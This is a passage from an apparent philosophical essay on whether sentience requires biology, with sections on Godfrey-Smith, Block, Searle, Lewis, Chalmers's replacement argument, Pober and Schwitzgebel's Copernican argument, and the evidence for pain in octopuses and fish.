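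Godfrey-Smith's more recent account concerns electrical rhythms. When a neuron fires, it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Engineers can transfer this network activity to a computer fairly easily. A brain also has slower, more diffuse electrical activity, including oscillations that span large areas. In this activity, charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes, and an EEG can detect the oscillations from outside the skull. The rhythms and the firing influence each other, but he takes them to be partly distinct.

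The brain's electrical rhythms vary with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in humans, and also in flies, bees and octopuses. Many neuroscientists regard them as a by-product of more important activity. Others think they help to keep the brain stable but contribute nothing to what a person feels. As evidence that they do more, Godfrey-Smith cites studies in which people did better at memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp pushed a slow oscillation into closer synchrony. This suggests that the rhythms contribute to memory, but a person could remember more without feeling any different.

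Godfrey-Smith also offers a more speculative reason, drawn from ordinary experience. While a person attends to a conversation, her mood, her tiredness, the sounds in the room and the position of her body all affect how things feel to her. He calls this whole an experiential profile. A large-scale pattern of brain activity that many influences modify at once seems to him the right sort of thing to explain it. Block has asked why, if rhythms in this activity matter so much, the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a good question and does not claim to have an answer.

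A programmer can write a model of these rhythms, but the model does not make charge flow back and forth through the machine. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system would need a new kind of hardware, with something like cell membranes at its nodes and parts whose size and shape affected the rhythms. The system might not have to be alive. A computational functionalist could object that the rhythms matter only because they coordinate firing, and that a shared clock signal could coordinate the parts of a chip. To answer this objection, Godfrey-Smith would have to identify something the rhythms do for experience that a clock signal could not.

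His view is functional in form, even though it is about membranes and ions, because he denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in whether they are conscious. He claims that a brain and a computer do different things, whatever program the computer runs. It is less certain that he belongs in Flavor One, where Schwitzgebel places him. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the make-up of nervous systems may affect only the fine details of cognition but greatly affect feeling. If so, a computer could perhaps match a fly's abilities in broad outline and feel nothing, which would be Flavor Two.

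### Organismic functionalism

Some functionalists, called organismic functionalists, think a state counts as a feeling partly because of how it helps a whole organism maintain itself and regulate its body. An animal dies if it can't keep its temperature, water, salt and energy within limits. A coarse account of thirst includes a lack of water, a desire to drink and a tendency to look for water. An organismic account also includes the role thirst plays in controlling the water content of a body that would otherwise fail. On this account, a chatbot that prints a complaint about thirst isn't thirsty, because it has no body whose water content it must control to survive.

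This view is more plausible for feelings than for thought in general. Playing chess does not seem to require a body that could die. But pain, hunger and breathlessness concern conditions that threaten an animal's survival, and their unpleasantness prompts the animal to change those conditions. An organismic functionalist can say that this is why anything feels bad to an animal.

Defenders of this view still have to specify how much self-maintenance sentience requires. A patient on dialysis can clearly suffer, even though her body no longer regulates its own blood chemistry. Most of her organs and all of her living cells still maintain themselves, and that may be enough, but defenders would then have to say whether the requirement applies to the body or to its cells. Plants also maintain themselves and regulate their water, but few people think they feel thirst. So self-maintenance is probably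 not sufficient for sentience, though it may be necessary.

An engineer could also build a robot that monitors its battery, avoids damage and replaces worn parts. If only regulation matters, this robot has some of what the view requires. It would fall well short if the view requires autopoiesis, in which a system continually produces its own components, as a cell does. Klatzmann and Doerig note that autopoiesis could matter in two ways. It might enable a special capacity, such as integration across the whole organism, and researchers could then study whether that capacity affects consciousness. Or someone might hold that autopoiesis produces consciousness whatever its observable effects, which would be a Type A view.

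### Searle's causal powers

Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) is the best-known source of the realizer form. The paper argues against the claim that a computer could understand a language by running the right program. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but produces good written replies in Chinese by following a program's instructions by hand. This person runs the program without understanding Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He later applied similar reasoning to consciousness.

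Searle thought that brains produce minds through their specific causal powers, as other organs and organisms produce other biological effects. He remarked that nobody expects to get milk and sugar from a computer simulation of lactation and photosynthesis. He allowed that a material other than human tissue might have causal powers equal to the brain's. He considered this an empirical question, like whether a substance with different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

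Searle did not say which of the brain's many causal powers produce consciousness, and without knowing that, nobody could use his view to decide whether an octopus is conscious. His view also faces a dilemma. If such a power affects how an animal thinks and acts, a functionalist can add it to the causal role and agree with Searle. If it does not, consciousness seems to have little to do with psychology. Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that both learn flexibly, represent themselves, cooperate with others of their kind and give up short-term gains for complicated long-term goals. He allows that one might be conscious and the other not, but thinks that anyone who asserts this needs to argue for it.

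### Block on mechanisms below computation

Block's "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025) defends the realizer form more cautiously. He distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the "subcomputational" mechanisms that perform them, and argues that most theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires those mechanisms. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block gave the example of an adding machine, which could use electronic circuits or gears and pulleys. The choice does not matter for addition, and Block asks whether it matters for consciousness.

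Block compares consciousness with reasoning and freezing. A machine that performs the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a machine can perform the computations that describe freezing without any liquid turning to crystal. Block thinks nobody yet knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. He told Carroll that he considers a biological requirement "equally plausible" but has no strong evidence for it.

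Block cares about what neurons do at a level below their computations, and does not think the material itself matters. Human neurons use ions such as calcium, potassium and chloride, but he is open to neurons that work by similar mechanisms with different ions or in a different substrate. Klatzmann and Doerig describe Type A as the view that what biology is made of matters, rather than what it does. This fits Block badly, although their example of Type A is the idea of subcomputational differences.

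Block's view is therefore hard to separate from a fine-grained functionalism. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) objects that any realizer carries out some lower-level causal role, so the dispute is about which level is crucial. Block accepts that people may argue about whether the lower processes are also computational, but thinks that at some level they are not. He may be right, and that would count against computational functionalism, but not against a functionalism that describes causal roles in non-computational terms. A keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), rejects the way Block divides the issue, on the grounds that roles and realizers in living conscious beings are too closely bound up to ask which of the two determines consciousness.

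Block's main candidate for the crucial mechanism is electrochemical processing. Signals travel electrically within a neuron and, at most synapses, chemically from one neuron to the next. Chemical synapses allow one neuron to inhibit another, although Block admits that some electrical synapses do this too. Experience can also alter the strength of chemical synapses, which allows animals to learn.

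Block supports this candidate by pointing to comb jellies, transparent sea animals that look like jellyfish but belong to a separate group. In the interview he said that comb jellies, at least at one stage, had a purely electrical nervous system and were an evolutionary dead end. Animals with electrochemical nervous systems gave rise to much more complex species, including humans. Block says the idea that electrochemical processing led to consciousness is speculation.

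The evidence for this claim is thin. A reader's comment below Carroll's transcript quotes Block's paper, which limits the claim to at least one stage of the comb jelly's life and notes that chemical synapses still connect the nervous system to the sense organs and muscles. The reader also objects that comb jellies are a successful group that has survived since very early in animal evolution, and that complexity is not evolution's goal. Block told Carroll that the evidence on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first from other animals is in flux, and that he was not sure whether biologists would accept the description of a dead end. A researcher quoted in the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Comb Jellies Uniquely Evolved to Sense Their World* says this nervous system seems weirder the more scientists investigate it.

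Even if the biology is right, the argument gives limited support to the realizer form. Comb jellies are one lineage and differ from other animals in many ways besides their synapses. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a purely electrical nervous system would be fast but hard to rewire through experience. If this is why comb jellies stayed simple, then chemical synapses helped other animals by making learning possible. An artificial system that learned equally well by other means would have the same advantage, and the history of comb jellies would not show that it lacked feeling.

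Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the alternation between electrical and chemical signals helps to explain experience, since it may just be a sensible way to build a complex nervous system. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau made a similar complaint about Block's paper. SelfAwarePatterns sums up Lau's complaint as "Where's the mechanism?" Block agrees that something is missing. He ends his paper by arguing that, if biology is crucial, finding out why will take a breakthrough, which people are less likely to make if they do not see the need for it.

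### Where Seth belongs

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is probably the most prominent living defender of biological naturalism, but other writers describe his position in incompatible ways. Block told Carroll that Seth thinks "the substrate, the material, the stuff" is important, whereas Block himself emphasizes mechanisms. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* counts Block among the "meat-based" theorists and places Seth between them and the functionalists, as a defender of substrate flexibility, the view that consciousness could occur in more than one substrate, though not in just any.

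Seth's own statements fit the second description better. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as systems become more brain-like or life-like. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, reads him as open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". If carbon or water mattered in itself, making a silicon system more life-like would not make its consciousness more plausible.

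Seth's reasons also concern what living things do. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) introduces his essay, which won the 2025 Berggruen prize and whose themes include time and survival. For an abstract computation, only the order of the steps matters, so a long pause between two steps does not change the computation. An organism cannot pause like this, because it has to keep acting to stay alive. This puts Seth near organismic functionalism. He is also a co-author of Chandaria and colleagues' paper, which treats theories about substrate as constraints on which systems can realize a given functional organisation. But it would be too strong to call him a functionalist, because he has not clearly said that an artificial system with the same self-maintaining organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of.

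### Lewis's madman and Martian

David Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) offers a way for biology to matter that does not depend on grain or any special property of living tissue. Lewis described two possible beings and looked for a theory on which both can be in pain.

The madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He does not groan or want it to stop. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects but a different realizer. He has a hydraulic system instead of neurons, and when someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

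A simple functionalism can recognise the Martian's pain but not the madman's, because the madman's state does not play the pain role in him. A simple identity theory can recognise the madman's pain, since he shares his brain state with other humans, but not the Martian's. Lewis combined the two by making pain relative to a population:

x is in pain ⇔ x is in a state that plays the pain role in the population appropriate to x

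The madman is in pain because he is in the state that typically plays the pain role in human beings, even though it does not play that role in him. The Martian is in pain because the inflation of his cavities plays that role in Martians. Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the population against which a being is judged. The population should perhaps be ours, since the concept of pain is ours. It should include the being, preferably as an unexceptional member, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species.

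On Lewis's functionalist theory, then, what an animal feels depends partly on what kind of animal it is. Suppose a cat has a rare disorder that prevents it from reacting normally to injury. The theory implies that the cat is in pain if it is in the state that normally plays the pain role in cats. The same internal state in an animal of another species might be thirst, or no feeling at all, if it played a different role in that species.

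Lewis's theory does not favour biological tissue, since it counts the Martian as being in pain although he has no nerves. It also makes pain depend on facts outside the sufferer. If the madman's condition spread to nearly all humans, his state would no longer typically play the pain role in humans. On the simplest reading of the theory, he would then stop being in pain, although nothing in his brain had changed. Lewis could choose a population that includes past humans, but this only delays the problem. He also thought that nobody is entitled simply to stipulate that a being is in pain if it is as odd as the madman, as unlike humans as the Martian, and the only one of its kind. If a being's suffering gives it a moral claim, it is strange that the suffering could depend on what others of its kind are like.

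### What follows for animals and machines

If the functional form of biological naturalism is true, the vet should ask whether the island animal's brain does what experience requires, such as supporting the right rhythms or helping to regulate a living body. Its fear and whimpering are then at least relevant, because they are part of what it does. If the realizer form is true, she should ask whether its unfamiliar signalling chemicals work by the right mechanism, and its behaviour might be very weak evidence. If the animal does feel pain, neither form gives her a reason to count that pain for less than the dog's, because both use biology only to determine who is sentient. Lewis's theory has the same limit, since it uses species membership to decide who is in pain and doesn't address how much the pain counts.

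This argument may strengthen the case for sentience in simple animals. Flies have brains of about 200,000 neurons, with large-scale rhythms that seem to be connected with attention. Godfrey-Smith concludes that people have more reason to be ethically cautious about many animals very unlike us than about present-day computers, whatever programs they run. But even *Hydra*, a tiny relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has similar rhythms, and he thinks jellyfish-like animals are probably not conscious. He also gives weight to having a point of view, which comes from sensing, acting and the processing that links them. He expects no sharp line between sentient animals and the rest.

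Block thinks people can judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious only by extrapolating from humans, based on either human computations or the mechanisms that carry them out. A sophisticated language model is closer to humans than an insect is in its computations, but further from them in its mechanisms. SelfAwarePatterns replies that this underestimates insects, since neuroscientists study computation in the brains of ants. Block gives each basis a 50% chance of being the right one. Someone who shares his uncertainty could not confidently rule out consciousness in either the insect or the language model.

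If either form is true, the case for sentience in computers is much weaker, but perhaps only for computers of the present kind. Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) notes that people often think the possibility of conscious AI depends on whether consciousness is closely linked to biology. Even a close link could leave room for artificial sentience. Godfrey-Smith thinks it would require new hardware, Block could accept different ions, and Seth thinks that life-like machines would be better candidates.

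Cerebral organoids, which are clusters of human brain cells grown in the laboratory, also become stronger candidates for sentience, though few people now worry about them. Godfrey-Smith expects them to raise practical problems quite soon, because they consist of living neurons and could have the activity that computers lack. An organismic functionalist would worry about them less, since an organoid has no body to regulate. Klatzmann and Doerig add that attributing consciousness too readily to living things such as embryos raises serious ethical problems, so a biological naturalist needs to say which mechanisms matter before treating living cells as evidence of sentience.

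## Whether sentience could exist in a different substrate

Nobody knows exactly what nerves must do to sustain pain, so the vet cannot tell from the island animal's tissue whether it feels pain. Some philosophers think they don't need to know how brains support experience to show that unfamiliar materials could support it. They, too, write mostly about consciousness in general.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

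In the best-known argument, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Tom Cuda gave a version in "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985), and David Chalmers developed it most fully in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on earlier states and inputs. The grain is fine enough when this description determines everything the system is disposed to do.

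Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and tries to derive an unbelievable conclusion. Suppose a man at a basketball game has a throbbing headache, and a robot with chips instead of neurons has the same organisation but feels nothing.

1. A series of small replacements could lead from the man to the robot without changing the organisation.
2. The man has a headache and the robot has none, so somewhere in the series the headache either stops abruptly or fades.
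3. It does not stop abruptly. If it did, swapping one neuron could abolish a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law has a jump like that.
4. It does not fade. If it did, someone midway through the series would feel only a mild twinge while judging, quite rationally, that his head was throbbing.

Therefore, the robot has the headache too.

Step 4 relies on introspective report. Chalmers calls the person midway Joe. Joe has the same organisation as the original man, so by the terms of the example he says the same things about his headache. Chalmers adds the empirical claim that a rational conscious being whose mind is working normally is generally right about what he feels. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers does not count them as counterexamples because their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

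Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's new beliefs and desires would have to correspond to some change in how his brain works, but its organisation is the same as before.

In a second version of the argument, the change is sudden. Suppose the man sees red where his silicon duplicate sees blue, and that between them is a series of brains with 10% silicon, 20% and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines taking the circuit that distinguishes these two brains and installing it in the man's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip would make the apple on his desk look blue instead of red, or red again, and he would notice nothing,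 because his organisation is the same either way. Chalmers thinks the argument works equally well against the idea that experience disappears. On that view, flipping the switch could make a headache go from throbbing to faint and back while the sufferer, paying full attention, went on complaining of it in the same words.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd. If the replaced circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as before, introspection might well miss a real change in experience. A sceptic who already distrusts the robot's report of a headache can add that Joe's report comes from the same sort of process. Chalmers can answer that Joe is conscious and so has experiences to be right or wrong about, while the robot, on the sceptic's view, has none. That makes it odd for Joe to be so badly mistaken, but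 it is not independent evidence that his report is accurate.

### Chips that cannot do a neuron's job

Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block reject step 1 because they doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree and mention several obstacles besides timing. A cell membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels (pores for charged particles), which respond differently to different chemicals. Nitric oxide, a gas that acts as a signal, passes straight through membranes and affects structures inside cells. Blood flow and blood chemistry also matter, as do glial cells, which support neurons and influence their activity. Pober and Schwitzgebel conclude that probably only another biological neuron could reproduce all of this.

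Birch gives the practical example of the OpenWorm project, which since 2011 has been trying to emulate in software the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists have known since the 1980s. In 2014 its researchers put an early version into a Lego robot, which stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved when something triggered its touch sensors. The project has not fully emulated the worm's behaviour. Birch blames both a lack of money and the limits of a wiring diagram, which leaves out how strong each connection is, how experience alters it, and what happens inside a single cell. For example, when the worm steers towards a smell, one part of a neuron's axon tracks the position of the head, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two.

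The example shows that a faithful copy needs more detail than the wiring. Software might still be able to supply that detail, since a programmer could try to model the inside of each neuron as well.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. If glial cells matter, the surgeon can replace them too. If silicon cannot do what neurons do, no silicon duplicate is possible, and the principle of organisational invariance doesn't apply to silicon systems. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if no system without neurons, glia and the like could be conscious.

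If the objection succeeds, Chalmers can still claim that anything with the same fine-grained organisation as a person would feel what the person feels, but he loses his argument that something made of silicon could have that organisation.

The objection does not show that chips cannot feel. Pober and Schwitzgebel grant that humanlike consciousness might need something very like human neurons, but point out that other kinds might not. An octopus neuron would presumably also fail to replace a human one, and hardly anyone would conclude that octopuses feel nothing.

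### An argument from other planets

Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore offer an argument that does not require a copy of a human brain.

1. The universe, over its whole history, contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

Therefore, consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

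Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define all three by behaviour, so the definition leaves open whether the species feels anything. They assume that almost any species with a technological civilisation would qualify. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand civilisations would be one for every billion galaxies. In a survey they cite, scientists' median estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. Some astrobiologists think Earth's civilisation could be the only one, so premise 1 might be false, but it is cautious by the field's standards.

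Under premise 2, substrates differ substantially if their basic chemical building blocks differ. Life on Earth makes its proteins from twenty amino acids, and researchers have found thousands of other sets that also do well on some of the properties proteins need. Organisms that lived in sulphuric acid instead of water might use silicon alongside carbon. Pober and Schwitzgebel quote chemists who say that life with silicon in place of carbon as the backbone of its molecules is "almost certainly impossible".

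It takes fairly little for a substrate to count as substantially different. An alien whose neurons worked just like human ones but contained a few different amino acids would qualify. Block, who is open to neurons that use different ions, could accept the conclusion without changing his view. Pober and Schwitzgebel expect aliens with unfamiliar chemistry to have unfamiliar cells and brains too, but admit that this is speculative.

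Premise 3 rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness, which says that humans are not specially privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings with respect to consciousness. They treat this as a default assumption that evidence could overturn, just as cosmologists treat the assumption that Earth has no special position at the largest scales. If only 2% of the thousand species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They would be less lucky if 20% were conscious, and Pober and Schwitzgebel stipulate that at least 20%, or 200 species, are conscious.

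All 200 species could in principle share human chemistry, but Pober and Schwitzgebel doubt that they do. They would expect species that lack consciousness to have some important functional deficit, and they see no reason why every other chemistry should cause one. They also think people should assume by default that the human substrate is not special.

Premise 3 seems the weakest step. If fewer than 200 of the thousand species share human chemistry, the 20% figure implies that some conscious species lack it. Anyone who thinks that feeling requires human chemistry will therefore reject the figure and say that consciousness is as rare as the chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel would call this inexplicable luck for humans, but it is not clear that it is luck. Only conscious beings can discover that they are conscious, so humans would have found themselves among the conscious species whether these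 made up 2% of the total or 90%. Humans therefore cannot infer from their own consciousness that most species are conscious.

The expectation that a loss of feeling would cause a functional deficit is also open to dispute. Under the realizer form of biological naturalism, a different mechanism could remove feeling without making a creature any less capable. People who hold that view have no reason to expect a deficit, so the argument will mostly persuade those who already lean towards functionalism.

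It does, however, pose some challenge to the view that only Earth's chemistry can support feeling. Every known conscious being has this chemistry, but that is a poor reason for holding that view. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that every known conscious being also lives on Earth, which does not show that only Earth can support consciousness.

Pober and Schwitzgebel also describe a version that requires less sophistication and is more relevant to animals. If a million planets in an average galaxy eventually have species about as sophisticated as vertebrates, octopuses or some insects, there would be about 10¹⁸ such planets in the observable universe. This makes it more likely that some of these species have very strange substrates, but it does not fix the problem with premise 3.

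Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks people should assume that a substrate cannot support consciousness until they have a reason to think otherwise, and that the argument gives no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once people accept that consciousness does not need the human substrate, they have no good reason to exclude silicon in particular unless somebody shows that chips cannot support enough behavioural sophistication or that silicon is inferior for some other reason.

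Pober's default would also exclude the aliens unless their behaviour counted as evidence of consciousness, so he needs to explain why similar behaviour in a machine would not count. Birch offers a plausible explanation for language models, arguing that because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of feelings, they can describe feelings convincingly without having any. Aliens would not have learned their behaviour from humans. But this reason for doubt depends on how language models learn, and would apply whatever they were made of.

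### Whether an untestable view is false

Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no evidence could support Type A biological naturalism, the view that a machine could process information just as a brain does and still not be conscious. Researchers who study consciousness ultimately rely on what people say and do. Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in the same way. She answers every question as she would have before. A Type A theorist thinks that her experience has changed or vanished, but nothing she says could support this view, because its opponents predict the same answers.

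Probability theory makes the point precise. Let M be the claim that the material matters in itself for sentience, F the claim that the right processing is enough for sentience, and R anything the patient might say.

If P(R | M) = P(R | F), then P(M | R) ÷ P(F | R) = P(M) ÷ P(F).

Her answers leave the two claims exactly as probable, relative to each other, as they were before.

Klatzmann and Doerig mention a somewhat similar real case, in which researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported simple visual experiences. A Type A theorist must allow that the patient might have made these reports without seeing anything, however reliable the reports were.

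But an untestable claim can still be true, and Klatzmann and Doerig concede that Type A could be. A particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or did not, although nobody will ever find out which. If the patient's answers cannot support M over F, they cannot support F over M either, so anyone confident that she still feels her headaches has also gone beyond the evidence.

Chalmers faces this problem too. He says that if somebody installed his switch, the subject would report a constant red, and that this would be hard to dispute, though it would not be proof. But if both sides predict the report, it doesn't seem to count as evidence for either. The case for F then depends on whether Joe's error is too strange to believe, or on a preference for simpler theories.

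Klatzmann and Doerig object that Type A is "scientifically inert" and would lead to endless debate. That is a good reason for a laboratory not to work on it, but it has no bearing on whether the patient feels anything. Her doctor still has to decide whether to treat her headaches, and he has the same evidence of pain that he has for other patients. It would be hard to justify withholding a painkiller because of a theory that nothing could confirm.

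The argument also applies only if the chip matches the brain's processing exactly. If Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right that no chip could, replacing brain tissue would always change the processing and might change what the patient says, which would give researchers something to measure. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that such a biological requirement is testable if its defenders name the required feature and predict that consciousness will be present with it and absent without it.

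### Simulated pain and replicated pain

Birch worries that people could create sentient AI without realising it. In one of his examples, virtual insects evolve over thousands of generations and begin to tend their wounds, avoid places where they were injured and weigh the risk of injury against other goals. Nobody gave them these habits, and they have never encountered a real insect, so Birch thinks it would be wrong to dismiss their behaviour as mimicry. He would call them sentience candidates, his term for beings whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore it.

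Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, agrees with Birch that today's language models are not candidates for sentience but rejects his reasons for taking future AI sentience seriously. In his view, Birch fails to separate the general idea of an artificial mind from AI that works by computation, does not adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica, and begs the question by appealing to computational functionalism.

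A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, whereas a physical replica in a large enough tank would produce real rain. David Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* rejects using this analogy against AI consciousness. In terms of Block's comparison, the analogy supports Crane only if pain is more like freezing than like reasoning, and that is the point in dispute.

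The distinction between simulating and replicating consciousness does not necessarily favour living tissue either. Wiese (2024) argues that systems that replicate consciousness differ from those that merely simulate it in having a certain kind of causal flow. He thinks computers with the classical architecture lack this causal flow but other artificial systems could have it. Lerchner (2026) argues that manipulating symbols can never produce experience, and that any conscious artificial system would be conscious because of its physical constitution. Lerchner says explicitly that this argument does not assume that only living things can be conscious.

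The journal's thread on Birch (2025), *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, contains 21 commentaries, including Crane's, and no reply from Birch. His book suggests how he might answer the charge of begging the question. He admits that sentience might depend on very small-scale processes that a programmer could leave out and still recreate all of an animal's behaviour. "But we should not run that risk", he writes. So he needs computational functionalism only to be a realistic possibility. This would be a fair answer to the charge as Crane states it, but Crane could still ask what evidence makes the possibility realistic.

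Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews imagine a robot rat that behaves exactly like a real one. Kathinka Evers, a philosopher at Uppsala University's research ethics centre, CRB, asks whether they have paid enough attention to the change from carbon to silicon.

### McClelland's agnosticism

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that nobody has the evidence to decide whether AI could be conscious. He thinks doubts about current AI's consciousness are well founded, so he considers an imaginary system, Challenger-AI, which works on the same principles but has all fourteen of the possible indicators of consciousness that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed in 2023. These include flexible pursuit of goals and a way to monitor the reliability of the system's own perceptions. McClelland chose this example because such features would be strong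 evidence of consciousness in an animal.

He argues that justifying a verdict on Challenger-AI requires a deep explanation of consciousness, by which he means an explanation of why a given state comes with experience at all. Since he thinks nobody has one, he concludes that nobody can justify a verdict.

He illustrates the first premise with global workspace theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes at once. In a well-known experiment, people watching a basketball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The theory can explain why they are conscious of the players and not the gorilla, since only information about the players became widely available. But it does not explain why making information widely available should produce any experience.

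To support the second premise, McClelland points out that all the evidence for the theory comes from organisms. That evidence fits the hypothesis that a global workspace is enough for consciousness, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that a workspace produces consciousness only in a living body. He calls this obstacle an "epistemic wall". He thinks Challenger-AI's features are what one would expect whether it were conscious or only mirrored conscious processes, so they are not evidence for either possibility.

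McClelland thinks we can still draw cautious conclusions about animals, but it is not obvious why we could do so for animals and not for machines. If nobody knows which features of the human brain matter, nobody knows for certain that an octopus has them. McClelland can reply that an octopus shares far more with humans than a computer does, including neurons and a living body, so fewer of the competing hypotheses would exclude it. This seems right, but it makes the difference between animals and machines a matter of degree. The island animal and Pober and Schwitzgebel's aliens would fall between the octopus and the computer, and evidence about them would be weak but not worthless.

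In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, such as unity and a sense of oneself as a subject, and argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept can show which of them are. Experts also disagree. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. Schwitzgebel adds that no well-known argument is even meant to show that every possible future AI would lack consciousness.

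People who are agnostic about consciousness can still have some idea how to act. McClelland thinks sentience matters more to ethics than consciousness as such, and that people can learn enough about artificial sentience to guide their decisions.

### What could change people's minds

If OpenWorm's programmers could reproduce everything the worm does, including its learning, from a simple model of each neuron, step 1 of the replacement argument would look more plausible, although a worm's brain is tiny. If they had to keep adding more of the chemistry inside each cell, Godfrey-Smith and Cao would have a stronger case.

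Brain implants could provide evidence about people. Suppose patients with larger and larger implants began to say that their pains were fainter, and that the pains returned when engineers added one particular biological feature to the implant. That would support a biological requirement of the testable kind. If an artificial part supplied the feature just as well, the feature would not be unique to biology. If an implant changed nothing in what patients said or did, that would count against the claim that the missing feature affects processing, but it would not persuade a Type A theorist.

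Signals from distant civilisations would support premise 1 of the Copernican argument, and the discovery of life with different amino acids would support premise 2. Finding that life had arisen independently on several planets and used the same twenty amino acids each time would count against premise 2. None of these discoveries would show whether the organisms felt anything, so premise 3 would remain as uncertain as before.

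Saad usefully proposes asking whether each of these kinds of evidence bears on a biological requirement for consciousness. Suppose neuroscientists found that one electrical rhythm accompanied every human pain. They would learn a lot about how humans feel pain, but a being without the rhythm might feel pain in some other way. McClelland would want an explanation of why the rhythm feels painful.

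## What animals built differently from us show

Octopuses are the closest real match to the vet's island animal. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and their brains have no cortex, yet an octopus with an injured arm tends the wound. Anyone who catches or keeps octopuses has to judge whether the animals feel pain without a settled theory of what produces pain.

Functionalists can use biology to judge whether an animal feels pain. A doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles without thinking that measles consists of the rash. Similarly, a functionalist can treat an animal's nerves as evidence that something in the animal plays the role of pain, without thinking that pain consists of nerve tissue or that nerves make pain matter more.

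### Shared ancestry and shared function

Some of the evidence for animal pain comes from ancestry. Rats and humans inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor, so if those structures support pain in humans, they probably support it in rats too. We can infer this without knowing which structures matter, because rats have a version of nearly all of them.

Other evidence comes from function. If an animal gives up food to avoid injury, guards its wounds and seeks out painkillers, it may have some state that does what pain does in humans. The same inference can apply to animals whose brains are very different from ours, but it depends on knowing which functions matter, because a mere reflex can also protect the body.

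In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, written for the UK government, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) at the London School of Economics explain that the evidence from brain structure is weaker for animals more distantly related to humans. Other mammals have a neocortex with the same six layers as ours, and almost all scientists agree that they are sentient. In birds, the corresponding region has similar connections, but its cells are arranged in clusters instead of layers. Most scientists accept that birds are sentient too. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex. Invertebrates lack even the division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain, so the case for their sentience relies more heavily on behaviour.

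For a functionalist, unfamiliar anatomy is a reason to doubt that an animal feels pain only because it makes us less sure that anything in the animal plays the role of pain.

### Fish without a layered cortex

Fish are vertebrates, so they share a good deal of brain anatomy with humans, but they lack the part that people most often connect with conscious pain. Key (2016), in *Why fish do not feel pain*, argues that this settles the matter:

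1. Among vertebrates, the same basic function depends on the same structure.
2. In humans, feeling pain depends on a brain region with a particular arrangement of cells, local circuits and connections.
3. Fish lack these features.

Therefore, fish do not feel pain.

Key supports the first step with examples that hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on small clusters of nerve endings in the olfactory bulbs, turning towards something the animal sees depends on a layered structure in the midbrain, and locomotion depends on pattern-generating circuits in the spinal cord. He prefers this approach because only humans can report pain, and he thinks behavioural tests of pain in other animals can be unreliable.

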